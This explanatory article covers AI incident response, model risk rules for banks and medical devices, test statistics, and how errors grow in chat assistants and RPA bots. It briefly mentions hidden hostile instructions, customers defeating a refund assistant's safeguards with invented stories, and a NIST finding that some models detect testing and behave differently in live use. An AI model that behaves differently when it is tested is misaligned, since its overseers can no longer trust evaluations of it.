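# Detecting and Containing Failures in Open-Ended AI Deployments

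## What an AI incident is and what makes a deployment open-ended

AI incident management means limiting, detecting, stopping and repairing failures of AI systems in live use, and learning from them. It grew out of computer security, where organisations have long kept written plans for break-ins and outages. Companies now use chatbots and other AI systems with customers and in offices, where the systems encounter requests and situations that nobody anticipated. Testers cannot check these in advance, so some failures first appear with real customers.

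There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, lists this among the three problems his firm sees most consistently, according to TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) brought more than 400 people together to work on the problem. NIST now plans to revise its main guidance on incident response for AI, though the trade outlet MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines.

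### Failures, near misses, incidents and containment

A failure is any case in which a system does something other than what the people running it intended. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives the everyday example of an assistant that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks".

An incident is an event in which a system's failure or misuse causes harm or breaks a rule set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Suppose the same assistant unlocks the front door at midnight. This is a near miss if the resident sees the alert on her phone and locks the door before anyone tries the handle, but an incident if a burglar finds it unlocked first. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that NIST and two US security agencies adopted a similar definition of a near miss in October 2026.

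Containment is any step that stops a failure from doing further harm. The resident disconnects the assistant from the lock but lets it keep controlling the lights and curtains. She does not yet know why it opened the door, but she can contain the failure without knowing.

A hypothetical retailer's chat assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day and can issue refunds. In 1 conversation out of 10,000, it grants a refund that the shop's rules do not allow. On this measure it gets 99.99 per cent of its conversations right, but it still issues 10 wrongful refunds a day, or 300 in a 30-day month. Ordinary testing would probably miss the fault. If staff run 1,000 trial conversations before launch, and the trials perfectly resemble real traffic, there is about a 90 per cent chance (0.9999^1,000) that none ends in a wrongful refund.

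Each of those refunds breaks a rule, so each is an incident in the broad sense above. Other definitions may exclude them. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition in US federal law, which covers an event that endangers, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system, or that violates law, security policy or acceptable-use policy. The retailer gave its assistant the authority to pay refunds, so a mistaken refund fits this definition poorly unless the refund rules are part of one of those policies. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), reserves the term "AI incident" for unexpected behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what society or the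 organisation will tolerate. Under that definition, a retailer that had budgeted for ten bad refunds a day could say that it had no incident.

Raunak and Cihon (2026), both NIST staff members, propose in *AI Incident Management* to separate attacks on an AI system, such as theft of the model or hostile instructions hidden in its input, from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. They count hallucinations, which are confident statements with no basis in fact, as malfunctions. However, McGregor (2026) observes in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that misuse becomes a security incident if the system has guardrails that should have refused the request. For example, a customer who uses a made-up story to get a refund from a retailer's AI assistant has misused it. If the retailer had built in a check against such stories, the customer has also defeated a safeguard, and the security team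 has a reason to investigate.

### Narrow models and open-ended deployments

An open-ended deployment is a system in live use whose inputs, tasks or surroundings nobody can list in advance. A narrow model, by contrast, has one defined task, a known range of inputs and a correct answer to check against. Credit scoring is the standard example.

| | Credit-scoring model | Retailer's chat assistant |
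|---|---|---|
| Range of inputs | A fixed set of fields, such as income and missed payments, each with known limits | Whatever a customer types, in any language and any order |
| Correct answer to check against | Yes, but late: the borrower repays or does not | Only in part: the shop's rules settle whether a refund is due, but nothing settles the best reply to an upset customer |
| Same input, same output | Yes, until someone changes the model | Not reliably |
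| What it can do in the world | Produce a number for a lending process to use | Advise, promise and pay out money |

The difference in inputs affects how well each company can prepare before launch. A lender can reject an application that lists an age of 400, and it can test the model on thousands of old loans with known outcomes. The retailer can collect old conversations for testing too, but next week's customers may bring up a product recall or a postal strike that none of those conversations mention.

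Sending the assistant the same message twice may not produce the same reply. For each next word or fragment of a word, the language model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different word early in a reply can change everything after it. The assistant may also read order records and help pages, which change from day to day, so its input can differ even when two customers type the same sentence.

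Whether a system is open-ended depends more on the deployment than on the model. If the retailer used the same language model only to sort incoming emails into five folders, customers could still write anything, but the system could do only five things, and a clerk could check each of them. The contrast is also less clear if a lender uses the credit score to refuse applicants automatically, with nobody reviewing the decision.

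### Robotic process automation and agents

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that operates other programs as a clerk would, reading fields and making entries by fixed rules. A typical RPA bot opens invoices that arrive by email, copies the supplier number and the amount into the accounts program, and clicks "save". It doesn't have to contain any AI. Given the same screen and file, it does the same thing every time, so it looks like the opposite of a chatbot.

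The bot's deployment is open-ended because its surroundings can change. A supplier may move the total to a different corner of the invoice, an update to the accounts program may shift a field, or a pop-up window may cover a button. An American supplier may write 03/04 for the fourth of March, which the bot files under the third of April. The people who wrote the rules could cover the exceptions they had already met, but not the ones that new software will bring. If the bot stops with an error message, the damage is small and someone sees it. It is worse when the bot finds a plausible but wrong number in the expected place and enters it. A clerk would probably query an invoice for £40,000 of paper clips, but the bot will do so only if someone wrote a rule for it.

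An agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take actions as well as write answers. The AI Safety Institute uses a wider definition from an international standard, in which an agent is an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The retailer's assistant is a simple agent. It looks up an order, reads the refund rules and calls the payment system, and no programmer specified the exact sequence.

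Agents add that freedom to choose the sequence of steps. People write an RPA bot's script line by line. A chatbot without tools composes its own replies, but they do harm only when a person acts on them. An agent that misreads the refund rules can issue a payment without anyone intervening, and each step starts from the result of the last. Agents also tend to have credentials for several systems at once. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in the May workshop pointed out that cutting off one machine may therefore fail to stop an agent.

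### The response cycle

Most plans for AI incidents borrow their structure from computer security, particularly from NIST Special Publication 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces this guidance back to 1991. The current version, Revision 3, which Nelson and colleagues published in April 2025, is the source of the legal definition above.

The previous edition, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues dropped this model because, they explain, incidents have changed. They used to be rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually finish with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before drawing lessons. Revision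 3 therefore uses six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are continuous and make up the preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response. As part of continuous improvement, organisations collect lessons from all six functions and feed them back as soon as they arise.

In plain words, the cycle is prepare, detect, respond, recover and learn. For the retailer, preparing means deciding who may turn off refunds at three in the morning and keeping a record of the assistant's current model version and instructions. Detecting means noticing that the refund total is wrong. (NIST has a separate report on the obstacles to monitoring AI systems in use.) The retailer responds by switching off the refund function and finding the affected accounts. It recovers by correcting the fault, testing the correction and switching refunds back on. It might then apply what it learned by adding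 a test case or reducing the amount the assistant may pay without approval.

The four-phase incident response cycle from 2012 is still widely used, and the AI Safety Institute mistakenly attributes it to Revision 3. The two versions overlap enough that confusing them causes few problems in practice, except that the 2012 cycle puts learning at the end.

### Where AI strains the cycle

A system that nobody has attacked can still do harm. Security monitoring looks for traces of an intruder, such as a login from an odd place or a large transfer of data at night. A wrongful refund leaves no such trace, because the assistant uses its own credentials to call a function it is allowed to call, and the payment system records a valid transaction. According to MeriTalk, NIST's report on the workshop also says that a technically secure system can still produce incorrect outputs and unsafe decisions. NIST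 is considering revising its guidance in two parts, one on security incidents that involve AI and possibly a second on misuse and malfunction.

It is uncertain how common incidents without an attacker will be. Porter forecast that at least 80 per cent of unauthorised AI transactions "will be caused by internal violations of enterprise policies", such as oversharing of information or misguided AI behaviour, rather than by malicious attack. This is consistent with the retailer's case, where all ten daily errors come from the assistant's ordinary operation.

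The behaviour also may not repeat on demand. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* says that responders to ordinary software faults rely on a given input producing a given output, on a defect corresponding to a line of code, and on engineers being able to confirm a patch by replaying the failure. Suppose a particular conversation leads to a wrongful refund 1 time in 50. An engineer who replays it ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98 to the power of 10), and she would need 149 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. There may not be a single defect to find either, because, as Microsoft notes, bad behaviour can come from the interaction of training data, later adjustments to the model, the documents it retrieved and what the user wrote.

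Investigators therefore depend on records made at the time. The Coalition for Secure AI wants organisations to keep the instructions given to the model, the user's words, the settings and the raw output, because the same input will not generally produce the same output again.

Specialists disagree about how well the conventional incident response cycle fits AI. NIST's workshop report warns that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, writes in his abstract for NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* that responding to AI incidents is the same planning cycle with new assets, new people and new kinds of failure. In the same document, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity writes that the cycle still applies but that each phase has a specific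 weakness that agents make worse. Both men work for companies that sell in this market, but the refund case supports their view. All five steps make sense for it, but two are hard to carry out: detecting a fault that looks like normal business and proving that a repair worked.

### Developer and deployer

The retailer rents access to the language model behind its assistant from a developer, the organisation that builds the model. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use with customers or staff. The Coalition for Secure AI calls the developer the "provider" and the deployer the "consumer", so "consumer" here means the business, not the shopper. It makes providers responsible for the soundness of the model, its built-in safeguards and the security of the machines it runs on. Consumers are responsible for the instructions they give the model, the filters in their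 own application, compliance and detecting incidents.

What each side can see depends on which records it holds. The retailer has its refund ledger, its customers' complaints and any conversations it chose to keep, but it cannot look inside the model. When the developer or another vendor also hosts the agent, that vendor keeps the step-by-step record of what the agent did, while the company using the agent keeps the logs of the systems the agent acted on. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga makes this point in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and argues that the system logs are the better evidence because the agent does not write them.

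The developer can see many customers at once, while the retailer sees only its own deployment. Nelson and colleagues note that a service provider may notice an attack sooner than any single client by comparing events across clients. The developer could likewise be the first to notice a faulty model update that disrupts a hundred deployments on the same afternoon. But the developer does not know the shop's refund rules and so cannot tell a wrongful refund from a rightful one, which means only the retailer can notice the ten wrongful refunds a day.

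The retailer and the developer also control different ways of containing a failure. The retailer can turn off refunds and leave the chat running, or take the assistant off its website. It cannot restore last month's version of the model unless the developer still offers it. The developer can withdraw a version or suspend a customer's access, but either measure does more than is needed to fix one shop's refund problem, and the developer cannot recover the money through the shop's payment system. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to settle these matters beforehand, with terms on incident notices, audit rights and the preservation of evidence. Nelson and colleagues add that the contract should state what the provider may do on its own authority, including whether it may shut down a service immediately to contain an incident.

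## How narrow, well-specified models are assured

A lender can do most of its checks on a credit-scoring model before using it on real applicants. The developers write down what the model must predict and for whom, then test it on cases that were not in its training data. Colleagues who did not build the model look for faults. After release, staff watch for changes in the applicants and the results, and they repeat the tests before changing the model.

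US regulators have written versions of this method for banks and for medical devices. The bank version now explicitly excludes chatbots and agents, and trying to apply each step to the retailer's chat assistant shows why.

### The rules for banks and medical devices

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of relying on models. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), they also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

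The new text keeps the method but is less demanding. SR 11-7 told banks to review every model at least once a year. SR 26-2 leaves the timing to each bank and allows it to do little more than list and monitor models it considers immaterial. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

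SR 26-2 covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It does not cover software that follows fixed rules, such as an RPA bot that copies invoices. In a footnote, the agencies also exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank can therefore use the guidance for its credit-scoring model but must find its own controls for a chat assistant.

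The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer that makes a significant change usually has to apply again. This process suits a scanner better than an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress therefore gave the FDA power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes its future changes and how it will test them. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

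### Specification and permitted use

A lender might specify that a credit-scoring model should estimate the chance that an applicant for a personal loan of £1,000 to £15,000 will miss three payments in the first two years. The lender might permit its use for online applications from adults living in Britain, and forbid it for mortgages and business loans.

These details determine what the test data must look like. Staff can also use them to recognize when a proposed use has not been tested, for example if a manager wants to use the score for car loans. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it.

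The FDA draws similar limits. The December 2024 edition of its guidance describes hypothetical software that helps family doctors assess photographs of skin lesions. The approved plan lets the manufacturer add smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum. The manufacturer would need a new application to use a heat-sensing camera or to offer the analysis directly to patients. The patients' version could contain much the same model, but no doctor would see its output before the patient did.

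### Testing on unseen cases

Suppose the lender has records of 60,000 old loans. It builds the model on 40,000 of them and holds out the other 20,000 for testing. A model can do well on the loans it learned from by picking up their quirks, so the lender needs the held-out loans to judge how it will perform on new applicants. If the model gave 2,000 of the held-out borrowers a 5 per cent chance of default, about 100 of them should have defaulted. If 180 did, the model is too optimistic.

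Held-out loans from the same years may still be too similar to the ones the model learned from. The Federal Reserve therefore also mentions "out-of-time" testing, which uses cases from a different period. For example, a model built on loans from 2019 to 2022 could be tested on loans made in 2024. The FDA recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. Otherwise, a model might do well only because it has learned patterns specific to one hospital.

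For some failures, testers hope to see none at all. However, a clean test does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm (ln) of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

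If the retailer's staff run 30,000 representative test conversations and find no wrongful refund, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. At 100,000 conversations a day, that still allows up to 10 wrongful refunds daily. To lower the bound to one a day, staff would need to run 300,000 test conversations without finding any. If a person takes two minutes to check each conversation, the first test takes 1,000 hours and the second takes 10,000, or about five years for one full-time employee.

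The assistant would probably fail even the smaller test. At its true rate of 1 wrongful refund in 10,000, the 30,000 tests would produce three on average, and the chance of finding none is only 5 per cent. The retailer needs an assistant whose true rate is well below the bound it wants to prove if it is to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance is about 74 per cent.

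The tests also have to be independent. If staff write 300 customer stories and have software reword each one 100 times, they have 30,000 conversations but only 300 different situations. If the assistant handles every version of a story the same way, the bound is nearer to 3/300, or 1 per cent. At 100,000 conversations a day, that would allow up to 1,000 bad ones.

### Independent validation

People who have spent a year building a model are badly placed to find its faults. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by objective experts who know enough to understand the model, are independent enough to criticise it, and have the standing to get it changed. An analyst who finds a serious flaw but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.

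A good validator might notice a gap in the lender's 20,000 held-out loans. The lender knows the outcome only for people it lent to, so the data contain almost nothing about the applicants it turned away, some of whom will apply again. Even a narrow model's test data can therefore be less representative than they look.

Under SR 26-2, banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent business need requires them to use it sooner, they should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. The agencies also expect banks to validate models they buy from vendors, even though a vendor may keep the code and data secret. A bank can still compare such a model's predictions with what later happened to its own customers.

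### Watching for drift

The applicants a lender sees next year may differ from those in its test data. One common measure of this kind of drift is the population stability index (PSI). Staff divide applicants into bands and compare each band's share of the total then and now:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the lender sorts its applicants into three bands by credit score.

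| Band | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022 |
| Middle scores | 30% | 30% | 0 × ln(0.30/0.30) = 0 |
| Low scores | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.063 |

As a rule of thumb, analysts treat a value below 0.1 as little change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change worth checking, and anything higher as a major change. But a lender can lose money at values well below these cut-offs. If 1 per cent of high scorers, 4 per cent of middle scorers and 12 per cent of low scorers default, the expected default rate in this example rises from 4.1 to 5.2 per cent. That is about a quarter more defaults, even though the index stays below 0.1.

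The index also doesn't detect changes in how inputs relate to correct answers. If a large employer closes, applicants may look the same on paper but default twice as often. All the shares stay the same, so the index is zero. To detect this, the lender has to compare its predictions with actual repayments, a check the bank agencies call outcomes analysis. A model that predicts defaults over two years can take two years to prove wrong, although missed payments in the first months give some warning.

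### Controlling changes

A test result applies only to the version that staff tested. If the lender retrains its model on newer loans, the old results don't show how well the retrained version works.

The FDA's change control plans deal with this by fixing the tests in advance. In each plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, each linked to a particular test with a pass mark. The manufacturer sets the pass marks before testing, so it cannot decide afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough.

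One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under its plan, the new version must give significantly fewer of them, and its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. If it meets both conditions, the manufacturer can release it without a new application.

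In a second version of the scenario, retraining does not reduce false alarms, but the manufacturer finds that the model can now predict trouble before it starts. The manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions and nobody has shown that they are reliable.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device, so that small losses don't add up. Suppose a plan allows sensitivity to fall by up to two percentage points, and each of five updates loses one point. If the manufacturer compares each version only with the one before, all five pass, even though the fifth version's sensitivity is five points below the original device's.

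Although these plans are well developed as an idea, few manufacturers have used them so far. By the end of 2024 the FDA had authorised 1,016 AI-enabled devices, and Carvalho (2025) counted only 15 with a change control plan. Many of the devices are older than the 2022 law, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. However, a study of 2023 to 2025, reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, also found that most manufacturers did not use one.

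### A narrow model that failed in hospitals

Narrow models can also fail after release. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked its scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7 per cent.

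The researchers found that the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and Epic reported 76 to 83 per cent in its own documents. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. It would still have raised an alert in 18 per cent of all hospital stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model.

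This model had a defined task and known inputs, and researchers could check its predictions against what happened to each patient. But its good results elsewhere did not carry over to Michigan, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outsiders published a check on this scale. A narrow task makes proper validation possible, but someone still has to validate the model where people will use it.

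The Michigan team could settle the question from existing records because they had a definition of sepsis that they could apply to all 38,455 hospital stays. Anyone investigating a chatbot would have to read the conversations and judge whether each reply was good.

### The same steps for a chat assistant

The retailer can specify part of its assistant's job, such as the rule that customers may return undamaged goods within 30 days and must report damaged ones within 14, but it cannot completely specify "help the customer". Suppose a woman writes that her new kettle leaked over her late mother's letters and asks what the shop will do about it. The refund rules cover the kettle, but they don't cover the letters, how much sympathy to show, or whether the assistant may promise that the shop will "make it right".

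Representative test data are also hard to find. The retailer has old conversations, but those were with human staff or an assistant that could not pay out money. Customers may write differently once they learn that the new assistant can. Conditions also change after the test. Suppose the shop recalls a heater, and 2,000 of the day's 100,000 conversations are about it. If the assistant gives a wrongful refund in 1 per cent of those, that makes 20 a day, twice the maximum the staff had estimated from a test of 30,000 conversations with no wrongful refunds. Their arithmetic was correct, but the test included no conversations about a heater recall.

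For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed published work and held workshops with federal staff and about 200 outside experts. They conclude that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. They also note that some models can detect when someone is testing them, and so may behave differently in live use. A credit-scoring model does not raise this concern, because it receives the same fields and computes the score in the same way whether the applicant is real or invented.

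Scoring the test is also a problem, because there is no later repayment record to check against. Somebody has to read each conversation, look up the order and decide whether the refund was right. The retailer could use a second AI model to score the conversations, but that model makes mistakes too. If it misses one wrongful refund in five, finding none in 30,000 tests only bounds the rate at about 1 in 8,000, or 3/(0.8 × 30,000). This bound also assumes that the second model's misses are random. If both models misread the same refund rule, the second could miss every wrongful refund of that kind.

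Customers also adapt. A borrower can pay off a credit card to improve his score, but he learns the result only once per application. Someone talking to a chat assistant can try ten stories in ten minutes and post the one that works on a forum. Suppose 500 people a day copy a story about a parcel that arrived empty, and half get refunds they are not owed. Those 250 wrongful refunds are 25 times the old daily total. If the retailer tracks drift by topic, refund conversations might rise only from 20 to 20.5 per cent of the total, which gives a population stability index (PSI) below 0.001.

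Change control fails because too much changes. The developer may update the language model, staff edit the assistant's instructions, and the help pages it reads change from week to week. If staff edit the instructions every week and repeat the 30,000 tests each time, the checking takes 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time employees. In practice, retailers will run fewer tests and rely more on live monitoring and on giving new versions to a few customers first.

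Bank supervisors have begun to deal with what SR 26-2 left out. In April 2026 the OCC announced that the three agencies intended to formally ask how banks are using AI, including generative models and agents, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. On 4 November the OCC published a framework that helps its examiners assess such systems but creates no new requirements for banks. According to the law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC accepts that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary, or when model updates, instructions or a vendor's modifications change its behaviour. The retailer has the same difficulties.

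The FDA has not excluded generative AI from its rules. In slides on the subject, it notes that devices using generative AI may bring new risks and that it could require special controls, such as a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Some of the assurance would then come from monitoring live use instead of testing before release.

### Narrowing the scope until testing works

Supporters of the narrow method can reasonably reply that if nobody can test an assistant that is allowed to say anything and pay anyone, the retailer can build one with a smaller job and test that.

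This is quite practical for refunds. The language model reads the customer's message, which can say anything, and picks one of nine answers: eight reasons, such as "arrived damaged" or "wrong size", and "none of these". It has no access to the payment system. An ordinary program looks up the order, checks the price, the delivery date and any earlier refunds, and decides whether to pay.

Most of the method then works again. Staff can label old messages with the right reason and measure how often the model agrees. They can test each of the program's rules, including the cutoff between day 30 and day 31. The PSI has nine obvious bands. A customer can still lie about a broken kettle, as she could to a human clerk, but she cannot get a refund on an order that is 90 days old, whatever she says. The retailer has also removed the most expensive kind of error without making the language model more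 accurate.

Regulators give similar advice. For example, the OCC (2026) says that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks should understand what each AI system may do and what information and systems it can reach. Both sources suggest that a company should restrict a system's powers before it considers how sophisticated the model is.

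However, the restrictions have to stay in place. After launch, a manager might add a tenth answer called "goodwill gesture", with no rule for when it applies. The labelled messages would not cover it, and the retailer would again have an assistant that can give away money for reasons nobody has defined. Under an FDA-style plan, that change would need its own test and pass mark before it reached customers.

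Narrowing also makes the assistant less useful. Suppose that 30,000 of the 100,000 daily conversations fit none of the shop's categories. One customer wants to exchange one of two jumpers and put the difference towards a scarf, and another has a question about a gift someone else bought. If staff spend five minutes on each of these conversations, they need 2,500 hours a day. That is more than 300 people working eight-hour shifts, and the retailer probably bought a language model to avoid employing that many.

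A compromise is to let the assistant talk freely but leave payments to the tested program. This keeps most of the usefulness and limits direct financial losses. The conversation remains as hard to test as before, so the assistant can still give bad advice or promise a refund that the program then rejects. The retailer should accept the minor loss of flexibility in payments, but restricting the conversation in the same way would limit the assistant to a fixed set of options.

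## How small errors grow in automated work

One wrongful refund might cost the retailer £40. A small error like this becomes a large incident in four ways: the system repeats it at machine speed, every copy of the system has the same defect, other systems act on the wrong output, or nobody discovers it for a long time. Software without AI can also fail in all four ways.

### Speed, copies and chains

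A clerk who misapplies a refund rule may well notice something odd by the tenth case, but a bot with the same error will apply it to everything in its queue. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) is an inspector general's audit of bots at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government. The auditors warn that bots can read, write and delete thousands of records so quickly that staff may struggle to find an error before it does serious damage. GSA replied that its controls made it technically impossible for a bot to wrongly delete thousands of records before anyone noticed. The auditors answered that they were describing a general risk of robotic process automation, not something they had found at GSA.

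Copying an AI system makes its errors grow because the copies all fail in the same way, whereas human clerks usually make different mistakes. Suppose a retailer has five shops of the same size and gives each one the same assistant, which pays ten wrongful refunds a day. The retailer loses five times as much money as it would with one shop, but the accountants at each shop see only ten of the 50 wrongful refunds, so no single shop is any more likely to notice.

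The same applies to products with many users. According to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), Meta employees raised concerns that the company's Muse agent could be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. If they are right, the fault could affect many customers at once. However, a single correction can repair a shared defect in every copy.

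Errors also spread when one system's output becomes another's input. Suppose the assistant wrongly refunds several kettles and records the reason as "arrived damaged". The stock program counts the damage reports and cancels the next order of kettles, and the purchasing program bills the manufacturer for faulty goods. Both programs work correctly on the data they receive. If staff later reverse the refunds, they correct the customers' accounts but not the cancelled order or the manufacturer's bill.

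### Estimating the damage

Late discovery gives an error more time to grow. A simple formula combines that time with the speed of the system:

harmful actions ≈ rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop)

The rate is the number of harmful actions per hour or day, counting all copies. The time to detect runs from the first harmful action until someone able to act learns of the problem. The time to decide runs from then until that person chooses what to do, and the time to stop runs from that decision until the system stops doing harm.

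The retailer's assistant issues 10 wrongful refunds a day. If staff take 10 days to discover this, it will have issued 100. If managers then take two days to agree to switch refunds off, it will issue another 20, and if the switch takes an hour to work, that adds less than one. At £40 each, the 120 refunds cost £4,800.

The retailer would therefore gain almost nothing from a faster off switch, whereas finding the problem in 5 days instead of 10 would prevent 50 refunds. A faster switch matters much more for a system that makes 1,000 harmful transactions a second, because taking an hour to shut it off allows 3.6 million of them.

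The formula assumes a constant rate. Suppose instead that a customer posts a successful trick on a forum, and the daily number of wrongful refunds starts at the original 10 and doubles each day. After ten days, the total is 10 + 20 + 40 + ... + 5,120 = 10,230. About half of those happen on the last day, so the retailer could have roughly halved its losses by noticing one day earlier.

The formula also counts actions rather than harm. A £5 refund and a £500 refund each count once, and the formula leaves out consequences such as the cancelled order of kettles.

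### An RPA bot and one invoice

An RPA bot works through the screen, so a company can add one without altering the programs underneath, as *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) explains. This is convenient for a company with an old accounts program that nobody wants to rewrite, but the bot then depends on screens designed for people.

Suppose a joiner invoices the retailer £1,200 for shelves, made up of £1,000 for the work and £200 of value added tax (VAT) at 20 per cent.

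The bot logs in to the accounts program with its own user name and password. An expired password or an unexpected screen can stop it. *A systematic literature review on Robotic Process Automation security* (2022) lists failed logins, missing folders and full disks among the errors that halt a bot. These errors are a nuisance, but they only delay the invoice.

The bot finds and reads the supplier number, the date and the total. Older programs looked for each item at a fixed position on the screen. Newer robotic process automation tools can identify the field itself, so they can still work if it moves. According to *SHIELDA* (2025), a renamed field can still make a bot fail. *A typology of challenges in the context of robotic process automation*, by Kraus, Fißler and Schlegel, reports interviews with six consultants, who also mentioned changes to source data and websites. One said that the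 constant adjustments can "ruin the business case".

The retailer lets the bot process invoices of up to £2,000 and requires a manager to approve larger ones. This rule works only if the bot reads the amount correctly. A German supplier may write twelve thousand euros as €12.000, which the bot reads as twelve euros. That is well below the limit, so no manager sees the invoice.

**Write the entry.** The bot types the details into the accounts program and clicks "save". It then goes on to the next invoice.

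Exceptions, which are cases the bot cannot complete, should go to a person. A business exception occurs when an invoice breaks a rule, for example because the supplier is not on the approved list. An application exception occurs when the software fails, as when the accounts program freezes. The security review recommends that the bot log a business exception and continue with the next item, so that one bad invoice does not hold up the rest.

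A wrong entry that looks plausible produces no exception. Suppose an update to the accounts program changes the amount box so that it takes the price before VAT, instead of the total including VAT, and the program adds the tax. The box keeps its position and internal name, so the bot types 1,200 as before. The program adds 20 per cent, and the retailer's ledger now records £1,440 owed to the joiner.

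If the bot handles 100 such invoices a day, the retailer overpays by £24,000 a day. If staff discover this after 20 working days, they have 2,000 entries to correct and £480,000 to recover. They would have to ask each supplier for a refund, which most would probably give.

There is some evidence that bots fail this way. Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, interviewed 26 people involved with RPA at a Fortune 500 company, then asked its external auditors and 38 other audit specialists to review the results. According to Accounting Today's *Researchers identify key robotic process automation challenges*, they found that bots may keep running as usual after a process changes and produce bad data, which users may not recognise as bad. One leader knew of 185 bots in his organisation and conceded there could be more. If the IT department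 doesn't know a bot exists, it can't warn the bot's owner before changing a screen. The interviews don't measure how often these problems occur.

Figures for visible failures are easier to find. Průcha (2023) examined 12 bots, mostly at banks, in *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control*. He describes two as benchmarks that worked well and the other ten as problematic because they had only just gone into live use, so the sample is not typical. One of them successfully processed only 19 per cent of its cases, and two others 57 and 69 per cent. These success rates could include cases where a bot typed the wrong amount but finished normally. If so, there would be silent errors in addition to these failures.

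### What the ordinary checks miss

Companies had ways of catching clerical errors long before they had bots. Three common ones are exception queues, control totals and reconciliation.

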